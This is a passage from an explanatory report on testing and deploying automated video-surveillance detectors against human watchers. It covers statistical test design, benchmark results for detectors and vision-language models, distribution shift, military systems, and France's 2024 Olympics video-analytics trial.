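This correction can leave a test without a definite answer. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether settings for a laser-scan car detector, chosen in one condition such as clear weather, kept wrong detections within a limit in another, such as rain. When they treated each scan as independent, they got a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons. But successive scans show the same cars from almost the same position, and counting whole recordings instead gave an answer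 in only five comparisons. One dataset had thousands of scans but only 150 recordings, about half the 299 that a 1% limit requires.

### Sampling the watchers

Guards also differ from each other, as Donald's diamond-plant operators did, so a test with many events but few guards may be a poor measure of how guards in general perform. Doctors vary too. In *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022), eight readers missed between 31 and 82 cases each.

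Suppose guards' true recalls have a standard deviation of ten points, and the tester picks four guards at random. Their average recall will have a standard error of 10 / √4, or five points, even with unlimited video. To prove non-inferiority with a five-point margin and 80% power, the total standard error can't be more than about two points. Even with 25 guards, the choice of guards alone would produce a standard error of two points, leaving no room for other sources of error.

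Researchers in medical imaging deal with this through multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several doctors, called readers, interpret many patients' images. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the doctors and patients should be representative and that the analysis should account for variation in both. One method repeatedly draws random samples of the study's doctors and cases, allowing repeats within a sample, and recalculates the result for each sample. The spread of these results shows how much the study's result depends on which doctors and cases it included. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites advice to use at least four readers, preferably more. That study had 17 readers and 500 cases.

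The warehouse can avoid part of the problem by testing everyone on its rota, because it then doesn't need to estimate how guards in general perform. But the result applies only to that team, so a supplier who wants to claim that a machine matches "human guards" needs to test guards from many sites.

In tests on ordinary shifts, only the guards on duty see each event. If one guard is tired for a whole shift, all the misses from that shift are related. The tester should therefore group results from the same shift or guard, as with results from the same actor.

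### A full-size comparison

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with most of these features. In British breast screening, two people normally read each X-ray, and others settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. The researchers used past records from 50,000 women, replaced the second reader with software and had 22 specialists arbitrate. They fixed a five-point margin beforehand and grouped arbitration results by the pair of specialists who made each decision.

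Even with 50,000 women, the study had only 723 cancers to compare after exclusions. The usual arrangement detected 48.0% of them and the one with software detected 49.2%. The difference of 1.2 points had a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 3.2. The whole interval was well above the non-inferiority margin of −5, so the software arrangement was non-inferior for detecting cancer. The interval included zero, so the study didn't show that the software arrangement was superior. The result also doesn't support removing people entirely, because a person still read every image and specialists could overrule the software.

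Warren and colleagues used a stricter 2.5% chance of error. That choice would raise the warehouse's 495 events to 628.

### What an average can hide

The average of 49.2% in the breast-screening study combines very different results. The arrangement with the software detected 92.3% of the cancers that the original screening had found, but under 9% of those found later, between screenings or at the next one. Warren and colleagues expected this difference because the later cancers were much harder to see, and they reported the groups separately.

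An average for video can be just as misleading, as the north fence's combined recall for climbing and cutting showed. If nearly all the test events are climbs, a machine can score 95% overall and still miss most of the people who cut the fence. Once burglars learn this, most of them may switch to cutting.

A machine that meets the standard for each type of event will meet it for any mix of them. Patel and Jung make the same point about weather. But proving this for five types, with no misses allowed, takes 59 events of each, or 295 in all. Even a machine with 99% recall for every type would have only about a 5% chance of passing all five tests, so the owner would have to allow some misses and stage more events.

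Even in a large study, results for small groups are often uncertain. Of the 29 patient and equipment groups that Warren and colleagues analysed, 25 had fewer than 300 cancers each. For one make of X-ray machine, detection was 5.7 points lower with the software, but that group had only 35 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance. The owner of the fence should choose the few event types that matter most and make sure the test includes enough of each.

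### Ways round rarity

Sites with few events can stage them, simulate them or pool results from several places. Each method replaces years of waiting with an assumption.

Staging assumes that acted events are as hard to detect as real ones. At six staged crossings a night, the warehouse could collect 299 in 50 nights, although they would provide less evidence than 299 independent ones. Petrick and colleagues accept that studies may include more cases of a disease than normal, because this alone doesn't change sensitivity, the medical term for recall. But adding cases helps only if they resemble those the software will have to detect. Guards may also do better in a test with extra events than at work, because of the prevalence effect.

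Once someone has built a simulator, testing with it is cheaper than testing on real video. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends simulation as a supplement because collecting and labelling enough real test data takes so long. A simulator can place a climber at any point on the fence in any weather, but the results are useful only if the detector responds to generated video as it does to real video. The owner can check this by filming some crossings, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the detector's results on the two versions. If it detects the simulated climbers but misses the real ones, its results in simulation are weak evidence of how well it will work on site.

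A test can pool real events from many cameras. At one event per 1,000 camera-hours, 340 similar cameras would record 299 events in about five weeks. Pooling assumes that the machine works equally well on all of them. If it detects 99% of events at 30 sites and 60% at four, with equal numbers of events at each, the pooled recall is 94%, which is too low for the 30 sites and much too high for the four. The test sites should also not be the ones that supplied the training video. Petrick and colleagues warn that training and test data from the same place are more alike than data from different places.

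The owner of a new site can combine these methods. A pooled test can show that the machine works at most sites, and a test with 59 varied staged events on the new site's own cameras can reveal whether that site is an exception. A machine with a recall of 60% there would almost certainly miss at least one of the first ten events.

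## What current detectors achieve, and what happens at a new camera

Software is good at finding people and vehicles in a marked area when the camera is fixed and the view is clear. The evidence that it can detect fights, thefts and other behaviour is much weaker. Results also tend to get worse when the scene, the weather or the camera changes. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the video a system was built or tested on and the video it processes in use.

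### Four ways to turn video into an alarm

The simplest design applies rules to tracked objects. An object detector marks each person or vehicle in every frame, a tracker links the marks into paths, and a rule checks them. For the north fence, the rule could be to report any person whose path crosses the fence from outside. The same design can report a vehicle that stops in a no-parking zone or drives the wrong way. It can't report events that can't be defined by position, direction and time, such as a quiet robbery. It also fails if the object detector doesn't recognise someone climbing the fence, perhaps because a post hides half of their body.

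Such systems usually raise an alarm only after a detection in several frames. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* explains that raising an alarm on every single-frame detection would make even an accurate detector unusable. At ten frames a second, a detector that wrongly sees a person in 1% of frames makes 360 false detections an hour. If the system requires three detections in a row and the errors are independent, the rate falls to 0.01³ × 36,000, or about 0.04 an hour. A 20-second climb fills 200 frames, so a detector that sees the climber in 90% of them will almost certainly get three in a row. But errors in successive frames are rarely independent. A spider on the lens can look like a person for ten minutes, and requiring three detections in a row won't prevent that false alarm.

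This design is also fast. In *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026), a small computer with an accelerator chip took 65 milliseconds to find the objects in a frame and less than 1 millisecond to check the rule. A language model on the same computer then took about 43 seconds to write the alert. If an intruder needs 15 seconds to reach the warehouse door, the alarm has to sound before the text is ready.

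A second design is a classifier trained on examples of named events, such as fights or explosions. Marking the exact start and end of every example is slow, so developers often label only whole videos. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) explains that the model learns from these labels which parts of a video are abnormal. These classifiers suit events that look distinctive and have plenty of examples.

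Detectors don't necessarily fail on types of event that were missing from their training. *Learning Where and When* (2026) trained classifiers on UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance clips, while leaving out one event type at a time. Two standard models' detection scores for the missing type fell by between 3.5% and 9% on average across explosions, shootings, shoplifting and road accidents. That loss is modest, but a detector whose score was already low would still be poor.

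Developers can also name events in words instead of collecting examples. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (Warnasooriya, Hajian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds each person and compares the picture with four phrases, for lying on the floor, falling, fighting and sitting on the floor. The system had a frame-level AUC of 0.84 on indoor video from a Bangkok university, where guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.70 on ShanghaiTech, a set of campus videos whose events include cycling and vehicles, which none of the phrases cover. The system also ran on five live cameras, but Warnasooriya and colleagues report only its speed and stability there, not its misses or false alarms.

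A third design learns what is normal and flags departures from it. It needs no examples of events, so it could catch one that nobody foresaw. But it can't tell dangerous events from harmless unusual ones, so the first snow of winter may set it off. It may also miss an intruder who walks across the yard like everyone else. Normal activity also changes over time. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't adapt will raise false alarms, while one that adapts too readily may come to treat the events it should report as normal.

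The newest design uses a vision-language model, which takes images and a written question and answers in words. An owner can ask whether anyone is climbing the fence, and can change the question without retraining the model. The model can in principle use context, such as a sign that bans cycling, but it may focus on the wrong part of the picture. *Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model asked about traffic violations focused on a large car and a stop sign, and missed a distant car going the wrong way.

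### Sending only some frames to a large model

Vision-language models are slow. Zheng and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds for one to process ten frames, against 0.4 seconds for an ordinary object detector. Their system, Cerberus, therefore keeps the large model for frames that look suspicious. Before use, the large model describes ordinary video from the site, and a language model condenses the descriptions into about ten rules of normal behaviour. Cerberus then processes live video in four steps:

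1. It discards frames in which almost nothing moves, and draws red circles or squares around the movement in the rest.
2. A small model compares each remaining frame with the rules and with 339 general action labels. If the frame resembles the labels more than the rules, it goes to the large model.
3. The large model describes the frame in words.
4. A text-matching model compares that description with the same rules and labels, and decides whether to report it.

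The first two steps kept over 95% of abnormal frames, but the large model can't recover the ones they discard.

Cerberus is reported to run at 57.68 frames a second with "97.2% accuracy". The accuracy figure is its AUC as a percentage of the AUC of a slower system, which ran at 0.38 frames a second, and not the share of events it detected. Zheng and colleagues measured the speed on video to which they had added copies of normal frames, so that only 1% of frames were abnormal. On the original video, where between 17% and 75% of frames were abnormal, Cerberus ran at 4.7 frames a second. The higher speed is plausible for real cameras, which record few events. But copied frames add no new sources of false alarms, such as foxes or shadows, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms Cerberus would raise over a long quiet night.

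The precision and recall at a fixed threshold are more useful. The next table shows them alongside results from *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026), in which Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues cut surveillance video into short clips and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small general-purpose model, whether each clip was abnormal. NWPUC is another set of campus videos.

| System | Dataset | Unit scored | Precision | Recall |
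|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerberus | ShanghaiTech | Frame | 89% | 48% |
| Cerberus | NWPUC | Frame | 68% | 41% |
| Gemini, asked about anything abnormal | ShanghaiTech | Three-second clip | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini, also given the names of the events | ShanghaiTech | Three-second clip | 81% | 53% |

Both Gemini rows use the same prompt apart from the event names, and the second is the best result Yao and colleagues obtained. Naming the events made far more difference than any other change to the wording, so an owner who uses such a model still needs a written list of events. On a second dataset, CHAD, the best F1 score was 0.48, compared with 0.64 on ShanghaiTech.

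Cerberus flagged 48% of abnormal frames, but it may have missed fewer than half of the events, because a few flagged frames may be enough to report a fight. Its precision was high partly because 42% of the ShanghaiTech test frames were abnormal. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of normal frames. If only 1% of frames were abnormal, the same error rates would give a precision of about 10%.

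### General-purpose models on streamed video

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test of large general-purpose models. It tested 13 models on 481 clips that led up to an accident and 259 safe ones. The models saw each clip through a three-second window that moved forward 0.3 seconds at a time, and had to warn of danger. A warning was on time if it came after the danger became visible and at least one second before the accident.

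Gemini 3.1 Pro warned before the accident in 94% of the dangerous clips, but its first warning was on time in only 31%. The first warning was both on time and about the right danger in 20%, the best score of the 13 models. Models that caught more accidents also raised more false alarms. Results depended heavily on the setting, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 show.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Home and fixed surveillance cameras | Cameras in cars |
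|---|---|---|
| Dangerous clips with the first warning on time | 56% | 6% |
| Safe clips with at least one false warning | 23% | 82% |
| Average false warnings per safe clip | 14 | 39 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home looks unusual, like a person at the door at 2:30 in the morning, whereas ordinary traffic looks much like traffic just before a crash. The number of warnings overstates how many alerts an operator would see, because the model judged each scene again every 0.3 seconds and could repeat the same mistake. Predicting an accident is also harder than noticing someone already on a fence, so the results don't measure these models' recall for intrusions.

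None of the models could keep up with the video. The fastest had a median response time of 3.5 seconds, while a new stretch of video arrived every 0.3 seconds. Zhao and colleagues estimated that watching one camera with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost up to $12,000 a day in May 2026, assuming 28,800 requests a day, or one every three seconds. At the rate used in the test, the cost would be ten times as high. Cheaper models that anyone can download would have cost $49 to $109 a day, but they took over 100 seconds per request on the researchers' own hardware.

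Models built for streaming respond faster. In *TRACE*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told eight of them what to watch for and then played general, non-surveillance video at one frame a second. When the systems responded to a real target, the median delay was 0.2 to 2.1 seconds. But 41% to 82% of their responses were false alarms, and they missed 0.3% to 68% of targets. LiveCC missed the fewest targets, but 65% of its responses were false alarms and it scored only 13% for giving the right answer in time. These false-alarm shares are probably too low, because Ma and colleagues did not count responses after the last target in a video.

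Brief events are also difficult to detect, because many models see only a few of the frames. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested how well models count simple events. Gemini received about one frame a second, and Qwen received two. At one frame a second, an action that lasts half a second has a 50% chance of falling entirely between frames. At that rate, the thefts in Donald's diamond-plant video, which lasted two seconds at most, would have appeared in one or two frames each.

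Long video no longer has to slow these systems down. *Event-VStream* (2026) produced text at a steady speed throughout two-hour recordings from wearable cameras. That result doesn't show how often the system would miss events or raise false alarms. A limited search found no test of the newest general-purpose models on hours of surveillance video that reported misses, false alarms per hour and delay together. Models released since these tests may do better.

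### The cross-dataset audit of June 2026

An owner who installs a detector needs to know whether results from other cameras apply to the new one. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested this for models of normal activity, using four public datasets: Ped1 and Ped2 (pedestrian walkways), Avenue (a university path), and ShanghaiTech. The abnormal events include bicycles and carts on the walkways, and people running or throwing things.

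Rashidi used four existing image models, without training them further, to turn each frame into a list of numbers. For each dataset, the detector stored the numbers for normal training frames. It then scored each test frame by its distance from the five most similar stored frames, with a greater distance counting as more abnormal. Rashidi tested every combination of the four image models, four datasets to learn from and four to test on, for a total of 64 evaluations. In 48 of these, the test frames and the stored frames came from different datasets.

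| Image model | Mean AUC, same dataset | Mean AUC, different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.706 | 0.495 |
| DINOv2 | 0.725 | 0.490 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.686 | 0.511 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.698 | 0.501 |
| All four | 0.704 | 0.499 |

When tested on a different dataset, the detectors were on average no better than guessing. DINOv2 had the best average on the same dataset and the worst on a different one, while the reverse was true of ResNet-50. Rashidi concludes that DINOv2 had learned the details of the scene rather than what makes an event abnormal. On three of the datasets, the drop was almost the same with another standard distance measure.

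Individual scores varied widely around this average. The worst combination scored 0.340, so it usually rated normal frames as more abnormal than the abnormal ones. The best, trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on Ped2, scored 0.714. The average for training on ShanghaiTech and testing on Ped2 was 0.589, but for the reverse it was 0.384. An owner couldn't have predicted from the same-dataset scores which cameras a detector would do badly on.

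Rashidi also reports a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour, counting each wrongly flagged frame as one alarm. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the detector was flagging about 89% of normal frames at a threshold that catches 90% of abnormal ones. On a different dataset, the median was 32,456, close to the 32,400 that would result from flagging 90% of frames at random. The detector was therefore useless at that threshold. Flagged frames would run together, so an operator would see an almost continuous alarm rather than nine separate alerts a second. The figure doesn't show how many alerts a system would produce if it had to flag several frames before raising one.

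The audit has other limits. Its deliberately simple detector judges each frame alone, without tracking people or measuring movement. Even when trained on Avenue, it scored only about 0.62 there, while Warnasooriya and colleagues list published methods at 0.80 to 0.89. The datasets date from 2010 to 2018, and Rashidi used a non-standard selection of ShanghaiTech frames. Part of the drop also comes from different definitions of normal, since a bicycle is abnormal on some paths but not others.

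A competent installer would record normal video from the new camera before switching such a detector on. The audit shows what happens if the installer skips that step, so it doesn't show that a detector trained on that video will fail.

### How better detectors transfer

Stronger detectors also lose performance in new places, but some lose much less. The table gives frame-level AUC on datasets the detectors were not trained on.

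| Detector | Learned from | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), a trained classifier | ShanghaiTech | UCF-Crime | 0.56 |
| The same | UCF-Crime | ShanghaiTech | 0.56 |
| *VQ-VAD* (2026), a model of normal body movement | A separate set of human movements | ShanghaiTech | 0.75 |
| The same | The same | HuVAD | 0.57 |
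| *RoMod* (2026), general vision-language models without extra training | General images and text | UCF-Crime | up to 0.75 |
| The same | The same | UBnormal, which is computer-generated | 0.57–0.59 |
| *No Need For Real Anomaly* (2026), a system built on a vision-language model | Data with no anomaly-detection videos | ShanghaiTech | 0.85 |
| The same | The same | UCF-Crime | 0.82 |

The trained classifier did little better than guessing on the other dataset, although it beat every other method in the comparison. Detection based on body movement transferred better, presumably because people walk much the same way everywhere while backgrounds differ. With local training, *VQ-VAD* would have scored 0.81 instead of 0.75 on ShanghaiTech, and 0.65 instead of 0.57 on HuVAD.

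The last system is the best evidence against a general collapse in performance at new cameras. It reached an AUC of 0.85 on ShanghaiTech without any training on such datasets, while Cerberus reached 0.83 after learning the site's normal behaviour. Large models are trained on so many scenes that a new campus may resemble some of them. These videos have also been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores. The owner of a new camera also cannot work out a recall or false-alarm rate from an AUC alone.

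### Night, weather, camera movement and concealment

Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues list darkness, weather, changing light, moving backgrounds and camera motion among the causes of failure, but give no figures for them. Measurements of each condition on its own are scarce. The clearest measurement for night cameras comes from the 2020 ActEV leaderboard, where the best result was much worse on infrared cameras than on ordinary ones. The scenes may also have differed, so infrared might not account for the whole gap.

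The limited search found no separate figures for compression. The closest evidence is about low resolution, which can also remove small details. *No Need For Real Anomaly* attributes the system's weaker results on UCF-Crime, where trained classifiers did better, to low resolution. That explanation was made after the fact, and the datasets differ in other ways too. An owner can easily test the effect of compression by running the same recorded crossings through the detector at several quality settings.

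Some detector designs are unsuited to moving cameras. Cerberus first looks for activity by comparing each frame with the one before. When the camera pans, almost every pixel changes, so this step would discard very little. A model of normal activity learned from one fixed view has a similar problem. Many street cameras move, so a town would need to test the detector while operators turn and zoom the cameras, or give the detector its own fixed cameras.

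People who want to avoid detection are harder to detect because they can change their behavior as the detector improves. In an interview with The Cipher Brief about satellite imagery, a speaker from the field said that the targets are very small in the image and that other countries deliberately hide them. Pierson adds that developers must keep updating their training labels as camouflage and equipment change. Staged tests with actors in plain view don't measure how well a detector performs against concealment or changing tactics. A detector that scored well on past intruders may also do worse once new ones learn its weaknesses.

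### What is known about military detectors

Few accuracy figures for Maven have been published, and most are for objects rather than events. The first came soon after the Pentagon sent the software to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from small ScanEagle drones. After a week of combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One.

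The only direct comparison found between people and a detector comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, as summarised by The Kyiv Independent. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. The figures cover "various types of imaging data", so they may not apply to drone video. The summary doesn't include a figure for soldiers in snow, so the gap in those conditions is unknown. It also doesn't include the number of images or how often soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

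*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, gives another example of distribution shift. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. These figures come from a journalist's book, without a description of the test.

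Official statements are more positive but less specific. NGA, which now runs much of Maven, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that one goal it has helped with is improving models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but this doesn't establish that any model has done so. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports the agency's director as saying that analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the software's help. That figure measures only the volume of imagery, and analysts could have missed more or less of what was in it.

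MeriTalk reports that NGA has also begun to set common criteria for the accuracy and reliability of such models. The search found no test results under those criteria. It also found no figures for Maven's recall on events in live drone video, its false alarms per hour or its delay, and no comparison with a full crew on the same flights. The armed forces may have such results. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) stresses how much about military AI remains hidden, including how well it works in battle.

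Pierson nevertheless recommends making machines the default for first-pass detection and manual scanning the exception. The public evidence is too limited to support this for live video over troops, though it may be sensible for counting ships in satellite pictures, where an analyst can return to an image later.

### Where machine performance is well evidenced

The case for machines is strongest when the task is to detect simple movements of a person or vehicle in a normally empty area with a fixed camera.

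| Event and setting | Evidence that machines detect it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Person entering an empty, marked area; fixed camera | Good: certification tests in several conditions, with scores around 90% or higher | False alarms over months at the site |
| Vehicle stopping in a marked zone; fixed camera | Fairly good: a clear rule and a long-standing test | Published recall and false-alarm rates for individual products |
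| Falls and fights; fixed indoor camera | Moderate: frame-level scores on small datasets | Misses and false alarms per hour on live video |
| Theft, loitering and other behaviour that depends on context | Weak: results vary greatly with the definition and the scene | Tests on long, ordinary video |
| Events nobody has defined | Weak: detectors flag unusual scenes, but often the wrong ones | Any realistic measure of recall |
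| Events in live drone video | Very little published | Comparison with working crews |

Even the evidence in the first row comes mainly from staged intrusions and includes no comparison with guards. It justifies paying for a trial of an intrusion detector at the north fence, but the guards should keep watching during the trial. The evidence for replacing people who watch a shopping street is much weaker, and results from French public cameras give some idea of how much performance there can vary by type of event.

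## Two public deployments and what they measured

France tried out video detection software around the 2024 Olympics, and England uses radar to detect stopped vehicles on some of its motorways. Public bodies have published detailed results for both. The French trial had no pass mark, and its users rarely checked for missed events. The English road operator set pass marks in advance but started using its system before it met them.

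### The French trial and its evaluators

A French law of May 2023 let public bodies run detection software on live camera footage, to protect large sporting, recreational and cultural events from terrorism and other serious threats to people's safety. A decree listed eight types of event that the software could report:

- an abandoned object
- a weapon, carried or used
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
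- a person or vehicle entering a prohibited area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement, such as a sudden rush
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

The law banned facial recognition, and nobody could take a decision about a person on the strength of an alert alone.

The Paris police headquarters, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP, and the town of Cannes took part. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the other three used a product from Wintics. The Senate report *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025) counts 47 deployments at about 30 public events, using around 800 cameras in some 70 places.

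The government appointed an evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation) with an independent chair. One group of members was independent and included four members of parliament and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties. A second group represented the police, the transport operators and other users. Most of the evidence here comes from the committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee visited control rooms, but the users supplied the counts, and each chose its own indicators.

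The committee also started late and settled its evaluation protocol only on 25 July 2024, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony. By then the authorities had already written the technical requirements and chosen the suppliers. The protocol listed measures such as false alerts and the number of interventions, but set no level the software had to reach.

Officially, the software was meant to help operators, never to replace them. But SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in stations and trains and only a few dozen video operators, so at any moment nobody is viewing most of the cameras. If the software misses an event on an unviewed camera, operators will probably miss it too, as they would in an unattended watch.

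### Results by event type

The next table shows how often alerts were correct. An alert counts as correct if the event was real, even if no one needed to respond. The SNCF figures cover six deployments over 56 days.

| Event type | User and period | Alerts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a prohibited area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) |
| Entering a prohibited area | SNCF, six deployments | 893 | 660 (74%) |
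| Going the wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 (88%) |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 (90%) |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 (22%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six deployments | 629 | 206 (33%) |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 |
| Start of a fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 |

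The committee judged the software broadly satisfactory for intrusion, direction of travel and crowd density. Many of the false intrusion alerts occurred because a camera flattens the scene, so the head and chest of someone standing on a platform can overlap the track in the picture. At the Olympic site in Vaires-sur-Marne, moving branches, animals and insects also set off false alerts.

Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. During the Olympics, 94 of SNCF's 168 false alerts for objects came from station furniture, and another 35 from reflections, puddles and similar features. More seriously, the software sometimes mistook people sitting still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. It could also miss an abandoned bag if a passer-by stopped beside it, because it could not recognise individuals and so could not tell the passer-by from the owner.

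The software gave too few alerts for crowd movements to judge how well it detects them. RATP had set it to react only to fast movement, and it gave no such alerts during the Olympics. That may mean that no crowd rushed, or that the setting was too strict.

The committee rated fire detection as very unsatisfactory, although four of the police's seven alerts were correct. Seven alerts are too few for that proportion to mean much, and the mistakes were basic. The software mistook car headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs and sunlit fountains for fires. The police also tried detection of fallen people while setting up the system, but dropped it before the operational phase because it confused people with objects of similar size. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a person on the ground.

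Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival in May 2024, the software raised alerts for outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, but it missed some police officers' guns, especially those worn close to the body. At the Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it detected soldiers' guns and an imitation gun won at a fairground stall, but still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

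Cannes also had by far the most alerts. The software raised 37,194 during the festival, and officers reviewed 25,639 of them. None required anyone to go to the scene. The town raised the alert threshold for later events, and its staff reported far fewer false alarms. A higher threshold also tends to cause more missed events, so the reported drop in false alarms does not by itself show that detection improved.

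One of the report's headline figures is that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but its own counts show that at most 78% were. Across all six deployments, SNCF recorded 233 false intrusion alerts. Only 179 of its intrusion alerts came from outside the Olympics, so at least 54 of the false ones came from the Olympics. Adding the 168 false alerts for objects makes at least 222 wrong alerts out of 989. The difference is small, but finding it requires the raw counts, which is a good reason to publish them.

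The trial also gives a clear example of distribution shift. The users set up their cameras for the Olympics in fine weather, but the Games began in heavy rain, and they had to turn off detection on some cameras for a time. The software did worse at night, and better in corridors than in open spaces.

### Why misses went uncounted

All of these figures measure precision, not recall. To find the events the software missed, someone has to watch the same video independently. The committee asked several times for this check on at least a sample of the footage, but only some users did it, and only occasionally.

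SNCF compared the software's alerts with the incident reports that reached its control room. It found that the software had missed none of the reported events within the types, places and times it was supposed to cover. This is weak evidence of good recall, because incident reports leave out events that nobody noticed.

The same check also revealed a gap in camera coverage. On 30 July 2024 there were difficulties at the Gare de Lyon, a large Paris station, and SNCF examined whether the software should have reported overcrowding. None of the cameras set up for crowd density had a view in which the software could have detected any, so SNCF did not count this as a miss. That is fair to the software, but a station manager would also want to know what share of dangerous crowds in the station the whole system would report, including those outside the view of any suitable camera.

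The Paris police made no such checks on their own initiative. While visiting Vaires-sur-Marne during the Paralympics, committee members saw that the software had reported two police patrols inside the detection zone. They asked whether other patrols had entered without being reported. The police checked and found that those two were the only ones that day. Two detections out of two are consistent with almost any recall, but the method is good because patrols often enter prohibited areas and their movements can be recorded without the software. If the police had repeated the check every day, they would have had a useful estimate of recall with almost no extra work.

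The committee also wanted staff to stage events by leaving a bag or walking into a prohibited area. The lack of checks was attributed to shortages of time and staff. The committee accepted this explanation for crowd movements, which are hard to stage, but was less convinced by it for other events.

Even the good results are hard to interpret without recall figures. Some users chose strict settings to limit false alerts. A typical density setting required more than ten people, at over five per square metre. SNCF's five density alerts during the Olympics were all correct, but a detector that reports only the most obvious crowds can easily be right every time. Without a count of the crowds it missed, it is impossible to tell whether the perfect precision came from a reliable detector or an overly strict setting.

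### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The committee distinguished between technical and operational false alarms. A technical false alarm is a software error, such as mistaking a reflection for a person. In an operational false alarm, the software correctly reports what it was set up to report, but the event does not interest the operator. The committee's example is a worker on the railway tracks who is in a prohibited area but is authorised to be there.

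The two ways of counting give very different results for the same alerts. The table covers the Olympics.

| Alerts | Total | Technically correct | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, prohibited area | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| RATP, abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| SNCF, abandoned object | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 (7.8%) |

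For RATP, 14 of 2,085 alerts were relevant, or about one in 149. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts for objects, 81 were for cleaning or maintenance equipment. The committee's "broadly satisfactory" verdict on intrusion therefore refers to how well the software recognised people in the marked areas, not to how often its alerts were relevant to operators.

A buyer needs the technical count to compare two products, since neither can determine who has permission to be on the tracks, and the operational count to estimate how much useless checking a site will have to do. An alert for the contractor who climbs the north fence with permission would be correct in the technical count and false in the operational one.

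Some cases are less clear. If a traveller stands next to a suitcase but just outside the camera's view, the software will flag the suitcase as unattended. The committee notes that this alert could reasonably count as correct, because an operator can check it and may prefer to. Under SNCF's own rule for objects, a bucket or a broom was irrelevant because its contents, if any, were visible. A closed bag or a gas cylinder might be relevant.

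Most of the remedies involve changing how the site uses the software. Users could limit detection to certain hours or set a minimum interval between repeated alerts from the same camera, which RATP fixed at 30 seconds. Operators had no way to pause detection on a camera while maintenance staff were working. Each remedy can cause the system to miss an intruder, who may arrive during a pause or just after a worker whose alert started the interval. A test of recall should therefore keep these settings on.

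### What Parliament did with the results

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded in February 2025 that the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial under modified conditions. By their count, alerts led to only eight interventions on the ground, one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF. They did not treat this count as decisive, because an alert can also be useful when an operator checks it and finds that no one needs to be sent. All four users wanted to keep the software or at least extend the trial.

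The number of useful alerts in the police figures depends heavily on what counts as useful. The committee reports that 55 of the police's 431 alerts during the Paralympics had operational value and led the command room to act. If both reports are right, the command room must have responded to most of those 55 without sending anyone, for example by looking more closely at a camera.

The Olympics were also an odd place to test the software's usefulness. There were so many police officers, soldiers, private guards and volunteers that they often saw problems before a camera could help. The committee and the senators both concluded that the software was less useful during the Games than it would be at an ordinary event. In July 2026, Sacha Houlié, a member of the National Assembly who had supported the trial, argued almost the opposite, that the software works only alongside an exceptional police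 presence. Neither side could prove its point, because nobody had compared what staff detected at similar events with and without the software.

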